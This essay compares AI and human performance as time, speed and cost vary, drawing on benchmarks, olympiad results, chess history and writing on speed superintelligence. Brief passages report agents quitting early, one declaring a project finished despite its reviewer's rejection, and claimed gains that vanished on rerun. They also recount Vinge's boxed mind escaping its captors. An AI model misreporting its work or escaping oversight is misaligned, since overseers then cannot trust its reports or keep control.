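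In a toy model discussed on the AI Futures Project's blog, both curves are straight lines. The machine starts higher but climbs more slowly, so the human eventually overtakes it, and this happens later as machines improve. Once the machine's slope exceeds the human's, the lines never cross, and the machine's time horizon is infinite. A reader objected that real curves bend. Scores typically rise with the logarithm of the computation spent and then reach a ceiling, and the reader expected even Einstein to reach one given enough time. The reader also noted that METR's time horizons don't trace the machine's curve, because each model gets a fixed budget. If the curves have ceilings, the early slopes don't determine whose score ends up higher, as Machine E shows.

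### Measured curves

The best-known curves of score against time come from RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024. In it, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 8 hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, split into several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. In 2025 the AI Futures Project described the same contrast, saying that people usually do better on a hard task when they spend more time on it, whereas AI scores level off.

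The philosopher Toby Ord found the same pattern in METR's results for GPT-5 and other models. The human line rises steadily with cost, while the agents' lines flatten out. Ord points out that part of the contrast is built into the graph, because METR measures difficulty by human time, and an 8-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. But the flattening of the agents' lines is a real finding.

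METR (2026) drew newer curves using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated, partly by interviewing two leading contestants, that each further 1% cut in training time takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. It then tested six AI models over five days, each with a budget of up to $10,000 and a starting version that trained in 85.56 seconds.

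GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Opus 4.8 was ahead of a human with the same budget until spending reached about $3,300, after which the human would have done better. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a speedup of about 4%.

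The crossing point depends heavily on that rate. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, they would overtake Opus 4.8 at $120, and if they needed $10,000, they would overtake it at $14,400. The comparison also includes the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but leaves out what people spent on computing. The general pattern, in which people overtake the model as spending rises, is therefore more reliable than the figure of $3,300.

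By October 2026, the best model was ahead of human experts over a longer period. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 24 human experts and 20 models the same budgets on eight AI research problems: 40 hours of computation on one GPU or 120 hours of clock time, whichever ran out first. The humans and models chose the experiments, and a separate AI wrote the code for all of them. Compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it typically needed less than half as much GPU time to reach the same score.

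Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how soon each side reached them. Since December 2025 the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months. A slight improvement in a model's score at every hour can look like a large gain in speed, because the expert's curve is often almost flat near the end of a run and the model can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. The difference between the two rates therefore does not show that machines are getting faster much more quickly than they are getting better.

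Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether thinking for longer between experiments helps. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while an experiment was running, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model began to write down numerical predictions and to state in advance when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

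### Why a machine's curve goes flat

When a machine's score stops rising with more time, the machine may have reached its limit, or it may only have stopped working on the task. In *PaperBench*, humans overtook o1 after 24 hours. Recent experiments suggest some caution about concluding from such results that a machine has reached its limit.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects in which the agents could check their remaining time and money at any time. In both, the agents spent less than half of the budget for model use. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, although its own automated reviewer had just rejected the paper again. METR's software for the speedrun also had to nudge agents to continue because they stopped early.

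A model may seem unable to do a task only because its time limit is too short. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write training material for other models. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. On the part of the test where it had done worst, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

Other agents do run out of ideas. In *ResearchGym* (2026), progress on AI research tasks typically stopped after about nine hours. After that, the agents spent much of their effort on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments, apparently because they were losing track of what they had done. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared 135 research submissions by nine agents and found no evidence that longer runs gave better results. DeepSeek's agent, the slowest, took a median of 19.5 hours and was among the weakest. But this is poor evidence about the value of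 time, because the study did not control how long each agent ran. If weaker agents are generally slower, longer runs will be associated with worse results even if every agent benefits from extra hours.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) varied the time limit on 26 engineering tasks. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, but the Claude models gained more as the limit grew. Which of two machines ranks higher can therefore depend on the time allowed, as it can for a machine and a person. On five of the tasks, Opus and Sol worked either once for the full time or twice for half the time, with the better attempt counting. Two half-length runs never beat one full-length run on any task. More time in a single attempt helped more than a second attempt, as one would expect if later steps build on earlier ones.

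### Chess engines in 1997

In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one reader claimed that whenever AI has learned to do a task, it has done it far faster than people. If that were always true, there would be no machines like Machine A, and the question of whether they match the expert would not arise. Another reader couldn't think of any machine that was better than people but slower.

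Erdil replied that chess offers an easy counterexample. In 1997 Deep Blue, which ran on a supercomputer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Engines on ordinary computers were then rated only 2,400 to 2,500 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Kasparov was rated about 2,800, so an engine rated 2,450 could expect about 12 points from 100 games against him. But Erdil thought such an engine would have played at the level of the best humans if it had orders of magnitude more time than they did.

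A rough calculation supports him. By a common rule of thumb, doubling an engine's thinking time in those days added 50 to 70 points to its rating. Closing a gap of 350 points would therefore take five to seven doublings, or 32 to 128 times as long. If Kasparov took three minutes over a move, the engine would have needed about 1.6 to 6.4 hours.

Nobody in 1997 said a home computer could play world-class chess, but slowly. Erdil concluded that the reader's claim was true only because of how people use words. They say a machine "can do" a task only once it does the task at a useful speed, so every machine they describe this way is fast. Engines for the board game Go had a similar history. When they played like good amateurs, people called them weak rather than superhuman but slow.

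A critic answered that Kasparov would also have played better with six hours a move. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, people study a few promising lines very deeply, while the engines of the time spread their search over vast numbers of pointless ones. The critic expected extra time to help the human more, and added that a home computer with 16 megabytes of memory couldn't have made good use of unlimited time. Erdil saw no conflict with his claim, since a human player slowed down tenfold would also lose to a normal one at every equal time limit, yet would still be slow rather than incapable.

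Erdil asked whether a slow engine could equal what Kasparov did in three minutes, while the critic asked who would win if both had the same long time. If the critic was right about correspondence chess, the engines of 1997 were more like Machine D than Machine E, because they would have matched Kasparov's play at tournament speed but not his best play.

Erdil did accept a weaker version of the reader's claim, which is that a machine usually goes quickly from needing far more time than the best humans to needing far less, so the period in which it is capable but slow is short.

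### The Mathematical Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the period when machines could solve problems but needed longer than the contestants lasted about a year. Contestants, who are still at school, have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal by the contest's scoring. Google DeepMind reports in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. People had first translated the problems into the formal language Lean.

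Scientific American reported that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, while AlphaProof needed more than 60 hours for some of the others, including one that only five human contestants had solved.

Mathematicians praised the result, but some questioned the claim to a silver medal. Terence Tao called it "great work" that changed expectations about which challenges were within reach. In the online discussion *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser and Buzzard, 2024), Kevin Buzzard asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem, since the students would also have solved far more in that time. Eric Wieser, who had worked on the system, replied that a medallist probably also had to be human and under 20. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that with that much time the human competitors "would undoubtedly have scored higher".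 He added that the systems were still far beyond earlier theorem provers and that their times would probably come down.

Gowers's first remark is the objection about exams. The students stopped because the session ended, so their scores don't show what they could have done in 60 hours. AlphaProof equalled a silver medallist's timed score, but that doesn't show it could equal a silver medallist who had as long as it did. Its solutions were still correct, and one was to a problem that almost none of the students solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation, thinks AlphaProof solved this problem in a "very brute-force way". That puts it somewhere between an ordinary mathematician and the program that tries every proof. It was clearly far more selective than that program, which would not have found a proof of that length before the end of the universe.

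Gowers was also right about the times. In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that a new Google DeepMind system had reached that standard by solving five of the six problems. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and it finished within the four-and-a-half-hour limit (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This only partly supports the third premise, because Google DeepMind overcame the slowness within a year by using a different kind of system rather than by running AlphaProof on faster computers.

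The argument about fairness continued after AI models met the time limit. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* objected that AI models often produce many solutions and submit the one they judge best, as if several students had worked separately and submitted only the best answer. Tao also warned against treating a medal as a fixed measure of ability. He imagined a human team whose leader gives the students several days for each problem, lets them work together, and submits only their best answers. Students who might not win bronze under normal rules could then win gold.

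In one of Tao's variations, the students still have four and a half hours by the exam hall clock, but their leader puts them in a time-acceleration machine where they experience months or years. No examiner would accept that as keeping to the time limit. A fast computer does something similar, so although the 2025 result shows that the system met the students' deadline, the system may have, in effect, thought for longer than they did.

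The conditions still affect the score. *SoL-Pi* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, using the harness the paper introduces, solved three of the six problems of the 2026 Olympiad when every solution had to pass the Lean checker. Requiring a proof that a computer can check is much stricter than what the students face, so this result is compatible with the gold-medal result of the year before.

### Problems that nobody had solved

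Olympiad problems have known solutions, which at least a few teenagers can usually find in an afternoon. In research, a machine may be compared with people who have worked on a problem for years. In some of the first such comparisons, the machine was faster even in clock time. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right field could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, got them in a day or two.

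In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. METR notes that OpenAI published the model's probability of solving the problem at different amounts of test-time compute. A curve like this is more informative than the fact that the model succeeded, because it shows how the chance of success depends on the compute budget.

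The results of autumn 2026 are harder to place on any curve. Genewein and colleagues list several of the year's achievements, including a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, can break down in finite time. Another is a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. They say today's systems can do such work only at steep cost, but they give no running time or amount of compute for either proof.

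Even without those figures, a run can't have lasted longer than the model had existed, which for the models of 2026 means months at most. Specialists had more than fifteen years to work on the conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published in 2009, though few people can have worked on it full time. In clock time, then, the machine was not slower than the experts on problems like these.

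The proofs are weaker evidence for the value of long deliberation, because a large budget can be used for one long attempt or for many short ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in only one out of a hundred short runs. In 300 independent runs, it has a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once, and if a computer can check proofs, it can pick out one that works. To show that long deliberation matters, a developer would have to compare one long run with many short runs of the same total length, as *OWE-Bench* did on a small scale with pairs of runs.

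A limit set as a multiple of the expert's time also can't be calculated for an unsolved problem, because no expert has finished. The only known figure is the time people have already spent without success. If a machine solves the problem in less time than that, it has met the limit for any multiple of one or more, however long an expert would have needed. If it takes longer, nobody can say whether it was slower than the expert, because the expert might never have succeeded.

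## Whether faster thinking can make up for weaker thinking

Machine B finds the fault in 1 hour, within the expert's 8, but takes a hundred times as many steps. Its steps therefore accomplish less on average than the expert's, and it makes up the difference with speed. The general claim is that a mind below expert level can do expert-level work if it runs fast enough. More exactly, the claim is that if a machine does worse than the expert when both take the same number of steps, it can do as well in the same clock time by taking $k$ times as many steps, for some number $k$.

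The claim is too easy to satisfy if $k$ can be any number. The program that tries every proof could keep up with any mathematician on provable statements, but $k$ would have more than a hundred digits. For a performance threshold, the claim matters only if a speed-up engineers might build, say a thousandfold or a millionfold, is enough for nearly all the tasks the threshold covers.

### A dog's mind at high speed

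In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone could make up for weaker thinking. To consider whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up, he imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with advice that led to freedom. Three of those years would last about a minute and a half for the captors. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and said strong superhumanity would require more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life. He added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

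The dog is a good counterexample for a mind that lacks some ability altogether, but a weaker one for a mind that has the ability to a lower degree. A mediocre engineer can do a little of everything needed to find the fault, and much of the gap between that engineer and the expert comes from years of practice.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, agreed that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, but added that the line between weak and strong superintelligence may not be clear-cut. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and so much smarter that it can do things people can't do in practice.

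*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which a copy of a human brain, running at 10,000 times normal speed, writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is right, since four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of work without a break. But the copy can only write the thesis if the original person could have written it in four or five years. The example shows how much speed helps a mind that is already capable, but not whether speed can make a mind capable.

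*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading group notes on the book, suggests that a fast mind can do any task at least as well as a comparable group can. The group has to divide the task and spend time communicating, while the fast mind can do every part itself. A group benefits from members who think differently, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another. If this is right, 10,000 copies of a mind running at normal speed can't do any task that one copy can't do at 10,000 times that speed.

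One member of the reading group had counted significant scientific advances between 1800 and 2000. The number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, roughly as much as the number of scientists grew, so the extra scientists seemed to have added almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist described how experiments on graphene had gone from simple to extremely hard within a few years. If they are right, science needed the extra people just to keep up its pace, and the figures don't show that additional minds are useless.

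In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumed that speed and intelligence are independent, so making a system faster does not make it more intelligent. He distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever smarter machines, from a speed explosion, in which human-level machines design ever faster processors. If speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. If physics allowed it, an endless series of doublings would fit into four years without making the designers any smarter.

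Later in the same paper, however, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, meaning what a system produces or is disposed to produce. If such a measure includes a deadline, speed adds to intelligence, because a system that becomes ten times as fast can often produce something better in the time allowed. A machine can pass a performance threshold by becoming faster, whether or not we call that an increase in intelligence.

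### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks people differ from other possible minds only in speed and memory. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, and he defended it in a podcast interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
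2. The only hardware limits on human thought are therefore speed and memory, and people can extend both with pencil and paper or with computers.
3. Everything in the world has an explanation, and people can create explanations without any limit of kind.
4. Therefore any person can understand whatever any other mind can understand, given enough time and memory.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if automation could not overcome such a limit, the world would not be explicable, and that believing in an inexplicable world is like believing in the supernatural.

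Vinge's dog challenges the step from running any program to understanding anything. *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), a playful message to an online discussion group, shows that a dog can be a universal computer too. In its thought experiment, a trainer teaches twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The dogs see coloured lights and respond by pushing with a paw. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains onto an enormous computer and give them a tape containing a program for general intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius's brain. The dogs decide each step by majority vote, with a virtual electric shock for any dog that disagrees, and together they perform feats of genius.

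A kennel of poodles carrying out an expert's program step by step would pass a performance threshold, even though no poodle understands the work and somebody else supplied the program. But a machine below expert level doesn't come with the expert's program, and the poodles would never have written it. Carrying out such a program by hand is also extremely slow. Erdil estimates that a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so a person doing one operation a second would take about 32 million years to reproduce one second of an expert's thought.

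Deutsch can accept all this, because he doesn't think dogs create explanations. In his view, even sophisticated animal behaviour comes from knowledge in the animal's genes. He told Patel that one could probably give an ape a fully human intellect, but only by making intricate changes to its neurons, which sounds very like Vinge's clever rewiring. Both men therefore think speed is useless without the right program. They disagree about whether any program is as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. One reader of Deutsch's argument pointed out that people could not easily find out, since they can't think of ideas that are beyond human thought.

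A comparison with human experts doesn't depend on the answer, because experts are human. If Deutsch is right, a weak student can eventually understand what an expert understands, but his argument puts no limit on how long that takes. In a literacy survey, 21–24% of Americans scored at the lowest level and could not, for example, add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that all except those with brain defects could learn to if they wanted to, though they might first have to absorb a whole culture of logic, mathematics and physics. His answer supports the claim that some $k$ exists for people, but it doesn't show that a thousand or a million is enough. It gives even less support to the idea that speeding up a chatbot would be enough, since Deutsch wrote that making a chatbot better at imitating humans would not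 be a path to real AI.

### The fast undergraduate

A reader of Ngo's t-AGI proposal thought that an AI that reasons like an average undergraduate, but vastly faster than any human, could probably match a mathematician who has one year to work on a problem. The reader doubted that it could match one who has fifty years, because finding the right way to divide a problem into parts is often the hard part. Ngo, by contrast, had used Fermat's last theorem as an example of a long project that people can divide.

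The history of Fermat's Last Theorem supports both of them. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that any counterexample to the theorem would produce a very strange elliptic curve, a type of curve number theorists had studied for other reasons. Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that such a curve would violate a well-known conjecture. Wiles could then work on a separate problem, proving enough of the conjecture to rule the curve out. So the project did divide into parts, as Ngo said, but for more than three centuries nobody knew this was one of them. A fast undergraduate in 1950 would have had no reason to look there.

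A simple model shows why the length of the project matters. Suppose a project has several stages, and the researcher must choose an approach at each one. The expert can narrow the choice to two approaches, while the undergraduate must consider ten. Each complete combination takes a week to try, and nobody can tell whether a choice was wrong until the end of that week. The table gives the longest time the expert and the undergraduate might each need.

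| Stages | Expert | Undergraduate at normal speed | Speed-up the undergraduate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 weeks | 100 weeks | 25 |
| 5 | 32 weeks | 100,000 weeks | 3,125 |
| 10 | 1,024 weeks (about 20 years) | 10 billion weeks | About 9.8 million |

Each additional stage multiplies the necessary speed-up by five. A machine 5,000 times as fast as a person could make up for having an undergraduate's judgment on a seven-month project, but would fall far short on a twenty-year one.

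Suppose instead that a wrong choice becomes obvious within a week. The undergraduate then needs at most ten weeks per stage and the expert at most two, so a fivefold speed-up is enough however long the project is. Speed can therefore make up for poor judgment when mistakes show up early. A proof checker helps only partly, because it can confirm each finished step but can't tell whether the steps lead towards the theorem.

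The model also assumes that the undergraduate never learns. A person with a thousand years to study mathematics would soon be better than an average undergraduate. A language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed while it works, so anything it learns has to fit in the text and notes that the harness keeps for it. A fast human would probably turn speed into expertise more easily than a fast language model, unless developers also trained the language model on what it had learned.

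Experiments with language models suggest that extra computation can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave a small model extra computation on mathematics problems. The model could beat one 14 times its size on problems it already solved some of the time, but the extra computation hardly helped on the hardest problems. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had a model try to fix real software faults. With one attempt per fault, it fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one attempt was right for 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. A program could test each of these fixes. On tasks with no automatic check, the usual methods of picking an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Current models are much stronger, but more attempts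 still can't help with a problem if no single attempt has any chance of solving it.

### Dividing the work among short workers

If long projects divide as easily as Ngo thought, people who each work for a few minutes should be able to complete them together. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested this idea under the name factored cognition. In its relay programming experiments, each programmer worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes, then left code and notes for a stranger to continue. The programmers did not produce a correct program for most of the puzzles. Some of them might also have failed alone, so the failures don't by themselves show how much dividing the work hurt performance.

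Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) used an easier task. Participants judged arguments about film reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument and not the review. The group could detect some invalid arguments because a step looked implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps.

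Language models have since done far better when somebody else divides the task into steps for them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. It takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. The system called a small model several times for each move, chose the move by a vote among the answers, and made every move correctly.

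Voting makes a model much more reliable if its errors are independent. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of getting a million moves right. With a majority vote of three on each move, the chance is about 5%, and with five it is about 99%. Bostrom's poodles used the same method. In both cases, though, people supplied the program. The model's instructions included the strategy for solving the puzzle.

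Many real tasks lack such a clear recipe. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations, with the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different figures separately, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each action changes which materials are left, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. Errors also spread more in teams whose members worked independently than in those with a coordinator.

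Such comparisons can mislead when the budgets differ. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that a lead agent with helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. But its multi-agent systems typically used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, so some of the gain may have come from the extra tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) matched the budgets and found that a chain that built on its earlier attempts beat independent chains in 95.6% of the configurations tested. Those tests were mostly of reasoning problems rather than long projects, but the two half-length runs in *OWE-Bench* also lost to one full-length run.

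Genewein and colleagues mention a larger example from 2026, in which an AI system translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The original program was already divided into parts, and the translation could be checked against its behaviour. Someone designing a new program of that size would first have to decide what the parts should be.

### Speed and ability in people

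People who think faster tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing*, reviewed 172 studies with more than 50,000 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and the time people took on simple mental tasks was −0.24, so differences in speed accounted for about 6% of the variance in intelligence scores.

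On difficult problems, the relationship between speed and intelligence can reverse. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed data from 650 people and built a computer model of each person's brain network. People with higher intelligence scores took longer over difficult problems. In the simulations, lower synchrony between brain regions led to premature decisions, while higher synchrony allowed time to combine the evidence first.

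The result does not show that being slow makes people intelligent, since someone who can't see how to solve a puzzle may guess and move on, which produces a low score and a short time. In *The Time on Task Effect in Reading and Problem Solving*, Goldhammer and colleagues (2014) found that the relationship between time and accuracy depends on the task. Adults who spent longer on a reading question were less likely to get it right, but those who spent longer on a computer-based problem were more likely to solve it. Reading is routine for most adults, so a long time suggests difficulty, whereas persistence helps with a complex problem.

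None of the participants thought a hundred times as fast as the others, so the correlations can't show what such a speed-up would do. They do suggest that good solvers use extra steps to weigh more evidence, which a fast machine would have time to do. Schirner and colleagues did not test whether lower scorers would have caught up if they had spent as long on the difficult problems.

### Waiting for experiments

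Some steps in a task take the same time however fast a mind runs. A teacup that falls one metre takes about 0.45 seconds to reach the floor. To a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed, that would feel like a 75-minute wait to find out how the cup breaks.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of such waits. If thinking takes up a share $p$ of a job and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

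$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose the expert's 8 hours consisted of 6 hours of thinking and 2 hours of waiting for tests to run, so $p$ is 0.75.

| Speed of thinking | Thinking | Waiting | Whole job | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's speed | 6 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours | 1 |
| 10 times | 36 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours 36 minutes | 3.1 |
| 100 times | 3.6 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours 4 minutes | 3.9 |
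| Unlimited | 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 |

This table assumes that the machine thinks as well as the expert. A weaker machine that needs 100 times as much thinking, but the same tests, still finishes in 8 hours if it thinks 100 times as fast. But weaker thinkers also tend to choose worse tests. If the machine needs $w$ times as much thinking and $e$ times as much testing, and thinks $k$ times as fast, it meets the expert's time only if

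$$\frac{6w}{k} + 2e \le 8$$

A machine that needs five times as many tests spends 10 hours waiting and misses the deadline however fast it thinks. It could run some tests at the same time, but only those it can choose without knowing the results of the others.

Fast machines with weaker judgment should therefore do best in mathematics and programming, where ideas can often be checked quickly, and worst where a mistake wastes a week in a laboratory. To meet a threshold that covers virtually all cognitive tasks, such as TED-AI, they would have to do well in both. However, machines are not inevitably weak at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, the best model of October 2026 chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts did.

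### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, published by the AI Futures Project, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to explore how much speed would help AI research, where experiments take a lot of computing power. They imagine three companies with the same total computation, measured in H100-years. One H100-year is the work that one NVIDIA H100 chip does in a year.

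| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | A mixture, including some of the best | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

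AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland expect SlowCorp, which has less time and fewer staff than NormalCorp, to achieve very little. They guess that NormalCorp could do as much in at most about a tenth of its year. They argue that gaining time and staff should help about as much as losing them hurts, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about twenty times.

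They treat the two changes alike because the present speed of human thought doesn't seem special. Aliens who thought at one-fiftieth of our speed would regard an ordinary human company as an AutomatedCorp. If the aliens concluded that faster researchers would hardly help, they would be wrong by our standards.

Some readers doubted that the comparison is symmetrical. One argued that SlowCorp would fail partly because AI research has adapted to its present ratio of staff to chips, and that an unfamiliar ratio would, if anything, hold AutomatedCorp back too. Another, in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, thought that progress is really limited by the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, since nobody could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting only on systems as small as 2019's GPT-2. Greenblatt answered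 that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would give up a little over four years of progress in algorithms, a loss that seemed tolerable.

AutomatedCorp's researchers are all as good as the best humans, so the thought experiment doesn't support the claim that speed can replace ability. Even with 50 times as much working time and 50 times as many researchers, the company makes only about 20 times as much progress. If speed were its only advantage, Amdahl's law would put the share of the work that doesn't speed up at about 3%, which looks low for a field that depends so heavily on experiments. But Amdahl's law assumes the experiments stay the same, and researchers with 50 years to think could design better ones and run fewer of them. How far thought can replace experiments depends on the quality of the thinking, so a company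 of fast undergraduates would do much worse at this than AutomatedCorp.

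## Cost and speed as conditions of the threshold

AutomatedCorp's researchers work 50 times as fast as people and have a fixed number of chips. The AI Futures Project had already put figures like these into a definition. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The scenario's first big milestone is the superhuman coder.

### The superhuman coder

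In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define a superhuman coder as a system that lets an AI company use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run. The 5% is roughly the share of compute that Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI companies to spend on automated research by the time such a system existed.

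The speed requirement means that agents finish tasks 30 times as fast, "not necessarily that they write or 'think' at 30x the speed of humans". If the company's best engineer needs 8 hours for the obscure fault, a superhuman coder must finish in 16 minutes. Machine B, the fastest of the three, takes an hour, so none of them is fast enough.

A company with 1,000 engineers would have to run 30,000 of these agents, each working 30 times as fast. If speed and numbers were interchangeable, they would do the work of 900,000 engineers. But Lifland later gave speed more weight, treating a 30-fold gain in speed as equal to 30², or 900, times as many workers. Since there are also 30 times as many agents, the total is equivalent to 27,000 times the original workforce. This makes the superhuman coder one of the few milestones whose definition separates how fast agents work from how many work in parallel.

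Lifland and Jurkovic also define a time horizon differently from METR. In their forecast, a task counts only if the machine finishes it "at least as quickly and cheaply as humans". Machine A fails this test because it takes 80 hours. Machine C finishes in time, but it uses 80,000 hours of machine work. If the expert charges $100 an hour, or $800 for the job, Machine C passes only if each copy costs no more than one cent an hour to run.

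The rule didn't change any of METR's results, because METR had spent less on the AIs than it would have cost to use people. In early 2025 the AIs were typically about 30 times cheaper than people on METR's tasks, and about five times as fast on average. Lifland and Jurkovic also thought a looser rule would make little difference. They guessed that an AI that succeeded on 40% of tasks within human cost and time would reach only 45–50% if it could take ten times as long.

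One of their two forecasting methods treats efficiency as a separate step. The system must first complete month-long software projects with 80% reliability, at the same cost and speed as humans. It must then handle larger programs, vaguer instructions, several connected projects, and the company's own code. After that, it must go from human cost and speed to 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast.

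Lifland's median estimate for this last step was 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% interval from 1 to 48 months. Jurkovic's median was 6 months, and a group of professional forecasters had a median of 13.5 months. In December 2025 Lifland added a correction because he had reasoned about speed and cost, whereas the definition concerns speed and the number of copies. The corrected calculation gives 0.7 years with one set of data and 1.9 years with another. The efficiency condition could therefore delay the milestone by about two years, even if the machine could already do all the work.

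### What a company would rather give up

The AI Futures Project later dropped the 30-fold requirements. The main coding milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as a system that a company would give up all its programmers to keep. Using 5% of the company's computation, it must be as productive as those programmers would be without AI.

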